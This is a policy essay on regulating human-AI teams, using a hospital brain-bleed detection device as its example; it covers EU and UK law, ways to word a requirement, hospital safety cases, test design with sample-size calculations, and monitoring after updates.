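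Several regulators oversee recruitment, but none is responsible for how well recruiters and AI tools perform together. The data protection regulator audited companies that make AI recruitment tools and issued about 300 recommendations, all of which the companies accepted, according to Bird & Bird. The regulator found that some companies had not tested their tools adequately. Equality law also forbids discriminatory hiring. But neither the data protection regulator nor the equality regulator is responsible for checking whether recruiters reject more good candidates with the tool than they would without it.

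Parliament could fill such gaps in two ways. It could extend an existing regulator's remit, for example by making the body that inspects schools look at how teachers use AI. That would suit fields where inspectors already visit. Or it could create a central regulator responsible for high-risk uses that no sector regulator covers. The central regulator would need clear limits, since sector regulators might otherwise pass it any case that looked difficult or unpopular.

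The case for a central regulator is strongest where people use AI outside a workplace. In the experiment by Bean and colleagues, members of the public used chatbots to interpret medical symptoms. They had no employer, training or professional licence. Medical-device law probably applies to chatbots marketed for a medical purpose, but people also ask general-purpose chatbots the same questions. The only organisation a regulator could hold responsible for these conversations is the company behind the chatbot, which often develops the model too. In the EU, the AI Office now supervises general-purpose chatbots when the same company makes the chatbot and its model. It would need to test them with ordinary people, because the models in that experiment did far better on their own than with their users.

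## Writing a team requirement that fits existing AI law

A requirement for human-AI teams could go in a central AI law, in sector-specific rules, or partly in both. The choice affects which teams the requirement covers, how well its tests suit their work and how easily regulators can change those tests. It also affects whether manufacturers have to produce the same evidence twice, because AI law and product law already overlap for medical devices and machinery.

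### Central law, sector rules or both

Putting the requirement only in central law would cover fields that have no clear regulator for human-AI teams, such as schools and recruitment. But the legislature would have to write a single test for all kinds of work. If the test were vague, such as "effective" oversight, organisations would have to guess what evidence they need. A more specific test could be unworkable in some fields. For example, a rule that two people must confirm an AI system's output before anyone acts on it could work for facial recognition matches, but it might be unworkable in a control room, where an operator may have only seconds to answer an alarm.

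Sector rules alone would fit each kind of work better. A medical regulator could ask for a study of radiologists reading scans, and an aviation regulator could ask for simulator trials. However, sector rules would probably leave out schools and recruitment.

A split arrangement would put a short general duty in central law and let each sector regulator set the tests. The duty might read:

> An organisation that relies on a person to catch an AI system's errors must hold current evidence that the person and the system perform acceptably together, if an uncaught error could seriously harm someone's safety or rights. The sector regulator may specify what evidence is acceptable. Until it does, the organisation must choose a suitable method and record its reasons.

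This wording applies whenever an organisation relies on a person, whatever the legal status of the software. It would therefore cover a clinician using ambient voice technology, for example, which listens to a consultation and writes it up. HTN reports that, under MHRA guidance, these products are not medical devices if they only transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review. A requirement limited to approved devices would not cover that team, even though a clinician who overlooks a wrong dose in a drafted letter could seriously harm a patient.

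An organisation might try to avoid the duty by saying it does not rely on its staff to catch errors. It would then need to show that the AI is safe enough without their checks, and it could no longer tell patients or a court that a person checks the results.

The draft's last sentence covers the period before a sector regulator sets its tests. Without that sentence, a general duty could have no practical effect for years, much like the EU's postponed duties for high-risk systems.

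The split suits the EU best, because it already has a central AI law. Adding the general duty would probably mean amending Article 26 of the AI Act, and lawmakers may not want to change the Act again so soon. A member state could put a similar duty in its own hospital law, since Article 26 leaves deployers' other legal duties in place. But companies might argue that a national rule on AI conflicts with the EU's common rules. The UK has no general AI law to amend, so it would do better to start with a rule for hospitals.

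### How the AI Act fits with device and machinery law

Hogan Lovells' *The concept of human oversight over AI in medical devices* explains that in December 2025 the European Commission proposed separating medical devices from most of the AI Act. The EU's Medical Device Regulation has no human oversight requirement of its own, so it was unclear whether manufacturers would still have to design for oversight under the proposal. On 7 May 2026 the European Parliament and the Council reached an agreement that left the proposal out, so both the AI Act and the Medical Device Regulation will apply to the haemorrhage device.

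According to a recital in the final text, the European Union's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026), the Commission can reduce the overlap by limiting specific AI Act requirements where certain product laws, including the one on medical devices, already give equivalent protection. It would do so through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under powers in the main law. Because device law has no oversight requirement, the Commission would currently find it hard to argue that device law matches Article 14.

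That could change if lawmakers added a team requirement to device law. The Commission might then be able to remove part of Article 14 for devices, so that manufacturers had one set of rules. This would be a good outcome if the device rule required radiologists and the device to be tested together, but a poor one if it required only a clear display and the Commission treated that as equivalent. Drafters should therefore state in the device rule itself that manufacturers must show how people perform with the device.

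The EU has taken a different route for machinery. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, requires the Commission to add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to an annex of the Machinery Regulation. Machine makers will then find the AI requirements in the law they already use. The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to the machinery safety firm IBF Solutions.

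*Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, by the French occupational-risk organisation EUROGIP, notes that makers of AI-equipped machines do not yet have harmonised machinery standards on AI to help them, but must still meet all of the law's essential safety requirements. Until the Commission adds the new requirements, makers can rely on standards written for the AI Act where these address the same issues.

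The 2026 amendments also narrowed the definition of a safety component, which helps to determine whether AI in a machine is high-risk. According to the independent guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, AI used only for purposes such as user assistance, convenience or quality control no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. For example, AI that only advises a packaging machine's operator on a speed that wastes less cardboard is probably not a safety component, but AI that tells the operator when it is safe to reach in and clear a jam probably is.

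Many cases will be less clear. AI that ranks maintenance jobs sounds like user assistance, but if it ranks a worn safety guard too low, the guard may stay in use until someone is hurt. Manufacturers have an incentive to describe such a product as assistance, so an inspector should ask what the operator does with the advice and what happens when it is wrong.

### Using the same evidence under both laws

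When a device is covered by both the AI Act and product law, Article 8 of the Act lets the manufacturer include the Act's tests and documents in those that product law already requires, so it does not have to prepare two separate files. The table shows how this could work for the haemorrhage device, and how the hospital could use the same evidence to meet a team requirement.

| Evidence | Medical-device law | AI Act | Team requirement |
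|---|---|---|---|
| Study of radiologists reading scans with and without the device | Clinical benefit and risk of user error | Whether people can oversee the device effectively | Starting estimate of how the hospital's team will perform |
| Instructions that state where the device performs badly | Safe use | Understanding of the device's limits | Limits on when the hospital uses it |
| Records of errors and overruled findings after sale | Manufacturer's monitoring | Monitoring by the manufacturer and the hospital | Check on whether the team still performs as expected |

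The study will serve all these purposes only if the manufacturer designs it to. One average accuracy figure may be enough to show a clinical benefit, but it would not show whether radiologists notice the device's errors. To show that, the study needs to include scans that the device gets wrong and record what the radiologists do with them. The hospital would also want separate results for less experienced staff, who may do much of the reading at night.

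Notified bodies, the organisations that assess products before sale in the EU, also have to judge the study. Their designations will use a fixed list of codes to state which types of AI system they may assess. These codes help a manufacturer find an assessor who understands image analysis, but they do not show whether the assessor has anyone who can tell a good study of radiologists from a poor one. Regulators could check for that expertise when they designate a notified body.

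### What standards on human oversight would add

A harmonised standard is a technical document that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that products following the standard meet the legal requirements it covers. Manufacturers can comply in another way, but they must then show that their product meets those requirements.

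A standard on human oversight could define what "effectively" means in Article 14. If it only listed design features, such as warnings and confidence levels, manufacturers could meet it with measures that did not protect clinicians in the knee MRI experiment. A better standard would have manufacturers test typical users on a set of cases, some with known AI errors, and report how many of each kind of error the users caught.

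Harmonised standards were still not ready when the EU changed the Act in July 2026. In 2025 the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC were drafting a standard that covered human oversight, record-keeping and transparency. Even a finished standard creates the presumption of conformity only once its reference appears in the Official Journal, so an official should check there before relying on it.

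A team requirement would still be necessary even if the standard were good. The presumption would help the manufacturer show that it had met Article 14, but it would not cover the hospital's duties under Article 26. A product standard cannot establish how many scans a particular hospital expects a radiologist to read overnight.

The drafter can prepare for a future standard by requiring "a recognised test method" instead of naming a document that may change. The regulator could then publish a list of accepted methods and add the standard when it is ready, if the standard requires testing people as well as the display.

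### Dividing the duties

The shared-responsibility model from the UK's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare is a useful basis for dividing the duties, and it has support among the people it would affect. MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare Call for Evidence* reports 761 responses. The charity Patient Safety Learning reports a strong consensus among respondents that accountability should not rest with a single person or institution. Healthcare professionals still wanted clinicians to remain accountable for their clinical work.

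These two wishes are compatible if each party is responsible for what it can control. Medical Protection, which represents doctors in legal disputes, reports that the Commission recognised the danger of clinicians becoming a "liability sink" and thought they should not be responsible for risks they cannot realistically manage. The table applies that principle to every party in the scan example.

| Party | Main duties | What it should not have to answer for |
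|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer (provider) | Test the device with typical radiologists, disclose its weaknesses and give notice of updates | The hospital's staffing decisions |
| Hospital (deployer) | Hold evidence about its own team, set a safe workload and act on poor results | Weaknesses that the manufacturer concealed |
| Radiologist | Use independent judgement, follow the agreed way of working and report problems | Errors that the working conditions gave them no realistic chance to catch |
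| Regulators | Specify acceptable evidence, combine results from many hospitals and stop unsafe use | Day-to-day management of the team |

The hospital should hold the main duty because only it can change both the staffing and how radiologists use the device. But shared responsibility can give everyone an excuse to wait for someone else. HSSIB's *Our response to the National Commission recommendations on safe adoption of AI*, from England's health safety investigators, welcomed both the shared model and the Commission's call for clear lines of accountability. The requirement should therefore specify who acts first when something changes.

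Suppose an update makes the device flag more healthy scans. Radiologists get used to dismissing the extra flags and begin to dismiss some real bleeds too. The manufacturer should have told the hospital before the update how many more false flags to expect. A radiologist who notices the extra flags should report them. The hospital should then compare the team's results before and after the update and, if they have got worse, go back to the old version or change how staff use the device. The regulator should warn other hospitals. If the manufacturer gave no warning, it should bear most of the responsibility for harm that occurred before the hospital had a fair chance to notice the problem.

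HTN reports that the National Commission recommended contracts partly to avoid leaving frontline staff with "the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities". Contracts are useful because they can reflect how a particular hospital works. However, a small hospital may have little power to negotiate with a large manufacturer, which could offer standard terms that pass most of the risk to the buyer. The law should therefore list the information that a manufacturer must supply regardless of the contract, including the device's known weaknesses and its results with less experienced readers.

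Medical Protection criticised the Commission for making no specific recommendations on updating product liability law. The criticism is reasonable, although the organisation has an interest in reducing claims against doctors. Dividing duties carefully will do little for the radiologist if an injured patient can still sue only the radiologist or the hospital.

### Who would enforce the duties in the UK

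The National Commission recommended that the MHRA use staged authorisation and continuous monitoring, and that it have stronger enforcement powers. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares staged authorisation to the L-plates that learner drivers display. According to Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026), a new phase of the MHRA's AI Airlock, a programme for testing regulatory methods, will look at how to monitor devices after hospitals start using them. The MHRA also promised draft guidance by December 2026 on managing changes to AI devices, and a consultation in 2027 on how to classify them.

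The classification matters because some devices get little outside scrutiny before sale. Quarterly Medical Law Review's *National Commission calls for evidence on the regulation of AI in healthcare* (2026) explains that manufacturers of low-risk devices declare their own compliance, while independent bodies assess medium-risk and high-risk devices. The National Commission found that manufacturers have put many AI devices in the lowest class themselves, and that regulators therefore know too little about those devices' risks and benefits. A hospital that buys such a device might receive no study of how people perform with it.

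The MHRA mainly regulates products and their manufacturers, so it is not an obvious choice to enforce a duty on hospitals. In England, the Care Quality Commission already inspects hospitals and could ask for evidence about the team when it does, with technical help from the MHRA. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have their own inspection bodies and would need separate arrangements.

Hospitals may not have the staff to do this work. Jennifer Dixon, chief executive of the Health Foundation, which provided research for the Commission, said the real test would be whether the NHS had the capacity, skills and systems to introduce and monitor AI safely. The Commission proposed a toolbox to help healthcare providers assess their readiness, and a shared collection of good practice. If that collection included worked examples of evidence about teams, a small hospital could adapt one instead of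 starting from nothing.

### Wording 1: a prescribed procedure

The simplest kind of rule tells the hospital how people and the device must work together:

> A radiologist must record an opinion on each scan before seeing the device's score. If the opinion and the score disagree, a second radiologist must review the scan.

An inspector could check compliance from time-stamped records, and staff would know what to do. The rule also addresses cases where a low score reassures a radiologist who would otherwise have found a faint bleed, because the radiologist has to commit to an opinion before seeing the score.

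But a busy radiologist could enter "normal" for every scan, look at the score and only then read the scan properly. The records would show perfect compliance. The hospital could try to detect this by looking for opinions that took only a few seconds, but radiologists could learn to wait a little longer.

The rule also wouldn't trigger a second review when the radiologist and the device both missed a bleed, because they would agree that the scan was normal. If they tend to miss the same faint bleeds, the second review would help less than expected.

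A prescribed procedure can also prevent improvements. If Swedish law had required two radiologists to read every mammogram, the MASAI trial would have needed an exemption to test having only one read most of them. A regulator should prescribe a procedure only when there is good evidence for it, and should allow exceptions for properly supervised trials.

### Wording 2: a performance threshold for the pair

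Another approach sets the result and leaves the hospital to decide how to achieve it. The percentages in this draft are invented:

> A hospital may use the device only if its radiologists, working with the device, detect at least 92% of brain bleeds and wrongly flag no more than 5% of healthy scans.

This rule comes closest to what patients care about. It would also let a hospital change its working methods without asking permission. The rule needs the limit on false alarms because radiologists could otherwise reach 92% by flagging almost every scan.

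The hospital's score would depend on which bleeds it counted. Suppose a team finds 98% of obvious bleeds and 70% of faint ones. If 10% of the bleeds are faint, the team detects 95.2% overall and passes. If 30% are faint, the same team detects 89.6% and fails. A hospital could therefore pass by leaving difficult scans out of the sample, while a specialist hospital that receives the hardest cases could fail even though its radiologists are just as good.

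The regulator could reduce this problem by supplying a standard set of scans or by setting separate thresholds for obvious and faint bleeds. But radiologists may concentrate harder when tested on a standard set than they do at the end of a shift.

A team can also meet a threshold when the radiologist contributes nothing. If the device alone detected 95% of bleeds within the false-alarm limit, the team would pass even if the radiologist accepted every result without looking. A rule based on a threshold should therefore also require the hospital to report how often radiologists correct the device.

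### Wording 3: a duty to present a safety case

The most flexible rule makes the hospital explain why its own arrangement is safe:

> Before using the device, the hospital must prepare a safety case showing that its radiologists and the device, working together, are acceptably safe for the scans, staff and working hours it intends to cover. The safety case must state what evidence would show that this claim is wrong. The hospital must review it whenever the device, staffing or workload changes significantly, and give it to the regulator on request.

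A hospital with a heavy night workload would have to deal with that problem, while one that used the device only during the day would not. A hospital could also use several kinds of evidence, which helps if it sees too few bleeds to calculate a reliable detection rate.

The main risk is paperwork nobody uses to make decisions. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, found that the aircraft's safety case should have identified the danger, but the people involved in preparing it had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway.

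A hospital could make the same mistake by copying the manufacturer's template and changing the name on the cover. Software can now produce a convincing document even faster, so a well-written safety case is weak evidence that anyone has thought about the risks. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written by the safety consultancy Adelard for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, lists generating safety cases among the possible uses of generative AI in the nuclear industry.

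The regulator can make evasion harder by asking for the underlying data and interviewing the radiologists who work at night. The hospital should also appoint someone who did not write the safety case to look for reasons it might be wrong. This costs money, and the inspector needs enough expertise to recognise a weak argument. "Acceptably safe" is also vague, so two inspectors might reach different decisions on the same evidence.

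For the haemorrhage device, the best option is probably a safety case with a minimum standard taken from the threshold approach. The regulator could require every hospital to show that its radiologists do no worse with the device than without it, and leave the rest of the argument to the hospital. It could also require a specific step, such as recording an opinion first, if results from many hospitals showed that this helped. A simple use that varies little between workplaces might not need a safety case.

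### The safety case: what the hospital is claiming

A safety case starts with a claim that someone could prove wrong. "The device is safe with human oversight" is too vague because it does not say which people, which scans or how safe. Suppose the hospital's records and a test on stored scans suggest that its radiologists find 88% of bleeds unaided. Its main claim might be:

> When our radiologists read adult emergency head CT scans with version 4.2 of the device, they find at least 88% of bleeds and raise no more false alarms than they do now, by day and by night.

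The version number, percentages and other figures in this safety case are invented. The claim names a fixed version because some AI systems keep learning while people use them. Adelard points out that the safety argument for such a system would have to cover every way its behaviour might change, and considers this infeasible in most cases. With a fixed version, the hospital can review its argument each time the manufacturer issues an update.

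The hospital then describes the setting. Adelard recommends considering the whole system that contains the AI before looking for hazards in the AI itself, so the hospital starts with ways a patient could come to harm rather than with the device's error rate. A patient with a bleed could go home. If the hospital uses the score to sort the queue, a patient whose bleed gets a low score may also wait for hours, even if the radiologist eventually finds it. A test that showed radiologists one scan after another would not reveal this delay.

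The description should also cover staffing. Suppose one radiologist reads 60 scans in a ten-hour night shift and spends two and a half of those hours on phone calls and other work. That leaves seven and a half minutes per scan. If radiologists had twelve minutes per scan in the manufacturer's study, its results may not hold at night.

### The supporting claims and their evidence

The main claim depends on the device, the radiologists, how the two work together and how the hospital organises the work. For each of these four, the table lists a claim, the evidence for it and a doubt that could defeat it.

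| Part | Supporting claim | Evidence | Doubt that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | The device finds 90% of bleeds on this hospital's scanners | The manufacturer's tests and a check on the hospital's past scans | The tests included few scans from the hospital's older scanner |
| Person | Every radiologist on the rota can find bleeds unaided and knows the device's weaknesses | Licences, training records and unaided readings of stored scans | Radiologists have lost practice since the device arrived |
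| Interaction | Radiologists reject no more than 4% of correct findings and rescue at least 16% of misses | A study of the hospital's own radiologists that includes device errors | Radiologists expected errors in the study and looked harder than usual |
| Organisation | Radiologists have at least eight minutes for each scan, and managers act on reported problems | Rotas, workload records and a log of responses to problems | The night workload leaves less time |

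The hospital can work out the 16% from the formula for the team's detection rate. If the device finds 90% of bleeds and radiologists wrongly reject 4% of those findings, the team keeps 86.4%. To reach 88%, it needs another 1.6 percentage points from the 10% the device missed, so radiologists must rescue 16% of them. If monitoring suggests the real rescue rate is 5%, the main claim is false even though the device works as the manufacturer promised.

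An update can let the hospital meet its claim even if its radiologists catch none of the bleeds the device misses. Suppose the new version finds 93% of bleeds and radiologists still reject 4% of its correct findings. The team would find more than 89% of bleeds from the device's correct findings alone. The hospital should then either raise the target or stop describing radiologists as a safeguard against the device's misses.

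For the claim about the AI, the hospital can use the University of York's method for machine-learning components, which Preston and colleagues describe. The method is to start from the wider system's safety requirements, then check whether the model's data, training and testing support them. The manufacturer would do most of this work, because it holds the training data. The hospital would check that the manufacturer's assumptions match its own patients and scanners.

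Even thorough work on the component leaves doubts about its reliability. Adelard notes that AI developers generally lack a full specification of how their system should behave, and that testing has limits when a system's reasoning is opaque. For example, nobody can list in advance every way a faint bleed might look on a scan. Adelard suggests that the wider system, including its people, could sometimes make up for an AI's uncertain reliability. Here, that means relying on radiologists to catch some of the device's errors, so the hospital needs evidence that they can.

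That is why the claim about interaction needs its own evidence. Adelard expects that operators may have to act as "intelligent supervisors" who can recognise signs of a fault in the AI, and recommends human-factors methods to help them develop an appropriate level of trust. The hospital should therefore not treat a high rate of agreement with the device as a success, because radiologists who trust it appropriately will agree with it less often on the kinds of scan where it performs badly.

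The York method for autonomous systems in their environment could help the hospital describe where and when it will use the device. But the hospital also needs to examine the work around the device, such as interruptions, shift handovers and pressure to clear the queue. This analysis was rare in the projects Preston and colleagues reviewed, so an inspector should look closely at this part of the safety case.

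### Dealing with the doubts

The hospital should write down its doubts before it collects the evidence, because people easily explain away problems once they have decided to buy a device. If the tests included few scans from the older scanner, for example, the hospital can run the device on stored scans from that scanner. If radiologists may have looked harder than usual during the study, it can compare the study's results with later records from ordinary shifts.

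Some doubts will remain because the evidence would take too long or cost too much to collect. The hospital may not know whether its radiologists will get out of practice over several years. It can still include the risk in the safety case, schedule unaided readings and state how far accuracy must fall before it acts.

In this example, the claim about the organisation fails at night, because radiologists have seven and a half minutes for each scan and the safety case specifies at least eight. The hospital could move the phone calls to someone else. It could also repeat the study with seven and a half minutes per scan, which might show that this is enough. If it can do neither yet, it should limit the main claim to daytime scans and use the device only during the day. A regulator could approve daytime use and ask for better evidence before the hospital extended it to the night shift.

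## Testing a team before approval and monitoring it in use

The hospital's safety case depends on figures such as the share of the device's misses that radiologists catch, so an assessor has to judge whether the test behind those figures was sound. The assessor might work for the regulator, the manufacturer or the hospital. Whoever runs the test should decide beforehand what to compare the team with, who will take part, which scans to include and what result counts as a pass. Otherwise they could easily choose a comparison that flatters the team after seeing the results.

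### Choosing the comparison

Suppose radiologists with the haemorrhage device find 92% of bleeds. Whether that is a good result depends on the comparison.

| Compare the team with | Question it answers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | Does the device help them? | Whether they add anything to the device |
| The device alone | Do radiologists improve on it? | Whether patients get better care than they do now |
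| Current practice | Would patients be better off? | Which part of the new arrangement made the difference |

For a hospital deciding whether to buy the device, the most important comparison is usually with its current practice, which may already include an older device or a second radiologist for difficult scans. But if the safety case counts radiologists as a safeguard against the device's errors, the assessor also needs the device's score when it reads the same scans alone.

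The MHRA also favours current practice as the standard of comparison. Its *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026), which is not formal guidance, covers seven products that the AI Airlock examined between April 2025 and March 2026. Some of the programme's expert advisers thought that automated transcription should perhaps make fewer than one error in 100. Clinicians replied that they could not guarantee that standard in their own notes. A regulator that ignored the errors in clinicians' notes could reject a tool that was better than what patients already had. Where current practice is poor, though, matching it achieves little, and the regulator may want a fixed minimum as well.

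### Choosing the people, the workload and the errors

The people in the test should resemble those who will use the device. Volunteers are often keen on new technology and may be more experienced than the night staff, so the assessor should recruit some of the least experienced radiologists on the rota. The conditions matter as much, because testing radiologists in a quiet room with no time limit will probably overstate how many errors they catch on a night shift.

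The test also needs enough AI errors. A device that misses 10% of bleeds would miss only one or two of 15, which is too few to show whether a radiologist catches them. The assessor can add, or seed, scans that the device got wrong. Real errors from stored scans are better than invented ones, which may be too easy to spot. The set should include false flags on healthy scans as well as missed bleeds.

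Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, propose a way to choose which other failures to test. The analyst draws a diagram of the work, marks each point where information passes between the person and the AI, and lists what could go wrong there. In their invented example, an AI recommends a new landing order to an air traffic controller after an aircraft asks to land unexpectedly. The recommendation might keep changing, or take too long to understand. The controller might then ignore the AI, or accept its advice without understanding it. A test that counted only wrong recommendations would miss these problems. The example does not show that the method finds more failures than existing methods do.

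Seeding may make radiologists suspicious if they meet many errors, so that they look harder than they would at work. It also makes the raw score misleading. The stronger team in the earlier invented example catches 94.2% of bleeds when the device misses 10% of them, but would catch only 86.6% if the device missed 30% of the bleeds in the test set. The assessor should therefore measure separately how often radiologists reject the device's correct findings and how often they catch bleeds it missed, then recalculate the overall score using the device's miss rate in normal use.

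### Simulation or live use

Several kinds of test are available before full approval. IMDRF's draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), which says it is neither regulation nor guidance, mentions studies of past cases, simulations, silent trials and studies in the intended setting. For devices that influence clinical decisions, it asks manufacturers to consider study designs that explicitly assess the human-AI team.

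| Test | What happens | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored scans | Radiologists read old scans with known diagnoses | Can include many bleeds and seeded errors | Readers know it is a test |
| Simulation | Staff work through a realistic shift | Can include dangerous errors and interruptions | Expensive to make realistic |
| Silent trial | The device runs on new scans but staff don't see its output | Shows how the device copes with real scans | Shows nothing about how people respond |
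| Supervised live use | Staff use the device with extra checks | Real patients, workload and consequences | Serious errors are rare, so results take time |

A silent trial tests only the device, because radiologists never see its output. The hospital can use it to measure how often the device is right on the hospital's own scanners, but not how often radiologists wrongly reject the device's findings or catch what it misses. People can easily mistake a silent trial for a test of the team because it takes place in a real hospital with real staff.

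The AI Airlock found a case where laboratory and real-world results differed. TORTUS, an ambient voice tool that drafts clinical notes, had two safety mechanisms. One removed invented content and worked well in both settings. The other blocked malicious instructions meant to manipulate the tool. It made a significant difference in virtual tests but not in real use, because clinicians weren't trying to manipulate the tool. MHRA reports that its experts are concerned that manufacturers may prepare for rare conditions and miss ordinary variation.

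A sensible order is to test on stored scans first, then run a silent trial, then allow supervised use at a few sites. A control room or cockpit would need simulation much earlier, because it would be unsafe to introduce a wrong alarm ranking into a working chemical plant to test whether the operator notices.

### What to measure

The assessor needs at least four measures:

- joint performance: the share of bleeds the team catches and the share of healthy scans it wrongly flags
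- wrongful acceptance: the share of the device's errors that the radiologist accepts
- wrongful rejection: the share of the device's correct results that the radiologist rejects
- time to intervene: how long a person takes to correct or stop the AI after an error becomes visible.

Results need to report wrongful acceptance and wrongful rejection of the AI's findings together, because a radiologist could avoid the first entirely by rejecting every finding, or the second by accepting every finding.

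Measures of joint performance should also reflect how serious the errors are. A team that misses two tiny bleeds that need no treatment has done less harm than one that misses a single large bleed. Participants in the Airlock proposed combining the frequency and severity of errors instead of relying on one precision score.

An average intervention time can hide dangerous cases. Suppose controllers have 90 seconds to correct a bad landing order. If nine take 40 seconds and one takes three minutes, the average is 54 seconds, but one controller in ten acts too late. The assessor should report the share who acted in time. It also helps to record how long each stage of the response takes. Adelard separates the first suspicion that something may be wrong from confirming the error, telling someone who can act, and stopping the harm. If operators noticed problems quickly but lost a minute finding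 the right person to call, better training in spotting errors would do little good.

### How many cases are enough

Suppose the rule requires a team to catch more than 90% of bleeds, and the manufacturer expects its team to catch 94%. A test score of 91% would not be enough, because a team whose true rate is 90% will often score 91% by luck. The assessor accepts a 5% chance of passing a team whose true rate is only 90% (the one-sided error) and a 20% chance of failing a team whose true rate is 94% (so the test has 80% power).

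The calculation has four steps:

1. Convert the two risks into distances on a normal curve. These are 1.645 for the 5% risk and 0.842 for the 20% risk.
2. Work out how much a single hit-or-miss result varies, using √(p(1 − p)), where p is the detection rate. This gives 0.300 at 90% and 0.237 at 94%.
3. Calculate the number of bleeds: (1.645 × 0.300 + 0.842 × 0.237)² ÷ (0.94 − 0.90)² = 0.480 ÷ 0.0016, or about 300.
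4. Allow for several scans having the same reader. With 15 bleeds per reader and a correlation of 0.05 between one reader's results, the number must grow by 1 + (15 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.7. This multiplier is called the design effect.

The test therefore needs about 510 bleeds (300 × 1.7) and 34 readers (510 ÷ 15). To pass, the team would have to catch about 474 of the bleeds, or 92.9%.

The last step matters because a radiologist who misses one faint bleed is more likely to miss another, so 15 results from one person carry less information than one result from each of 15 people. The calculation also assumes that every reader gets different bleeds. If all 34 read the same 15 scans, the test would reveal little about how readers do on other scans.

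The answer depends heavily on how far the team is expected to exceed the threshold.

| Expected detection rate | Bleeds before the reader adjustment | Bleeds after it | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | 1,300 | 2,210 | 148 |
| 94% | 300 | 510 | 34 |
| 96% | 120 | 205 | 14 |

A threshold just below what good teams achieve would therefore be very expensive to test. The size of the test also depends on the correlation, which the assessor has to estimate from earlier studies. If it were 0.10 instead of 0.05, testing the 94% team would take about 720 bleeds and 48 readers.

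Giving each reader more scans reduces the number of readers needed, but only up to a point. If each reader saw 60 bleeds, 20 readers would be enough, but the test would need about 1,190 bleeds in total. It would need at least 15 readers however many scans each one read, because a handful of radiologists can't represent radiologists in general.

### What the test costs

Suppose each of the 34 readers also reads 45 healthy scans, so that the test can measure false alarms. At eight minutes per scan, each reader works for eight hours in total and the whole group for 272. At an invented rate of £100 an hour, the reading costs £27,200. Testing the same readers without the device as well doubles this to £54,400. The manufacturer must also collect the scans, confirm the diagnoses and pay someone to run the study.

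A large manufacturer could spread this cost over hundreds of hospitals, but a rule that required a separate study for every product could push a small manufacturer with one product and few customers out of the market. Regulators could reduce the cost by keeping a shared set of scans and a pool of paid readers. They would have to keep the scans secret so that developers couldn't train their models on them.

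The main problem for a single hospital is that it has too few cases and radiologists. A hospital that sees 100 bleeds a year would need more than five years to collect 510, and it may employ only eight radiologists. If it makes a claim only about those eight, it doesn't need to allow for readers it hasn't tested, so about 300 bleeds would be enough. Collecting them would still take three years, and with three healthy scans for every bleed, each radiologist would spend about 20 hours on the test.

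A quick local version of the test could fail a good team. If the eight radiologists read 15 bleeds each, a team that really caught 94% would have only about a 40% chance of showing that it caught more than 90%.

The manufacturer should therefore run the large study, or several hospitals should share one. Each hospital can then do a smaller check for serious departures from the study's results, such as a rescue rate of 20% where the study found 60%. This check doesn't prove that a hospital meets the threshold, but small hospitals can realistically do it.

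### When the device changes

IMDRF warns that over-reliance may develop over time and may not show up in testing or early use. Its list of risks includes "verification fatigue" (people tiring of checking) and the loss of clinical knowledge. MHRA reached a similar conclusion in the AI Airlock and calls human oversight a "lifecycle variable". TORTUS scored 0.989 for precision in real use, out of a perfect 1, and workshop participants thought that such reliability might lead users to check less. The Airlock did not measure whether users checked less, so this concern is a reason to monitor them, but it does not show that checking declined.

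Updates are the most obvious reason to test again. A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer agree certain updates with its assessor in advance, along with the tests each update must pass. The Airlock examined a plan for an NHS tool that summarises patients' notes. Under that plan, the manufacturer could not make a planned change until the new version passed checks on things like invented content and completeness, and it would also monitor these in ordinary use. A team requirement could add a check on the people, for example whether clinicians still notice when the new version leaves out an allergy.

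Deciding which updates such a plan should cover is harder. NHS's *Exploring the future of medical device regulation with the MHRA's AI Airlock* asks whether a plan could include replacing the summarisation tool's language model, for example moving from Claude 3.7 to 4.6. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop* reports that participants thought most such replacements would fall outside a plan. That seems right for the team as well as the device. A new model may make fewer but different errors, and clinicians who had learned to look for the old errors might miss the new ones.

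Draft UK regulations published in 2026 would give these plans a legal basis, but only for products that an outside body assesses, which excludes the lowest-risk devices.

The effects of small updates can also add up. Suppose each of five updates lowers the radiologists' rescue rate by four percentage points. No single drop looks serious, but together they lower the rescue rate from 60% to 40% and the team's detection rate from 94.2% to 92.2%. The hospital should therefore compare each new version with the one it first approved, as well as with the previous one.

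Generative AI can also change a clinician's task without an update. The TORTUS study found output beyond the product's intended purpose in about 20% of real notes, even with safeguards active. A clinician who expects to check a transcript may not be ready to check a suggested diagnosis.

### When the work or the staff change

A human-AI team can change while the model stays the same. DeepX, which makes a tool for sorting skin lesions in pharmacies, explored with the Airlock whether clinicians could gradually stop confirming the tool's results. MHRA notes that removing this confirmation might change the device's risk, and even its legal class, without changing the model.

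Staff turnover has a slower effect. If two of the hospital's eight radiologists leave each year, half of those originally tested will be gone after two years. New radiologists could read a short set of stored scans with the device before they join the rota. The set would be too small to measure anyone's detection rate precisely, but it could be enough to identify someone who accepts nearly all of the device's errors.

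The hospital also needs a plan for what to do if the team fails, such as going back to the previous version of the device or no longer using it. Participants in the Airlock workshop pointed out that returning to work without AI may be unrealistic once staffing and working practices have changed. If the hospital cuts its night rota because the device speeds up reading, it can't simply switch the device off, so it should plan for this before making the cut.

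### Fading skill and vigilance

The unaided readings scheduled in the safety case can show whether radiologists are losing skill, but not whether they still question the device. To check that, the hospital has to see what they do when the device is wrong.

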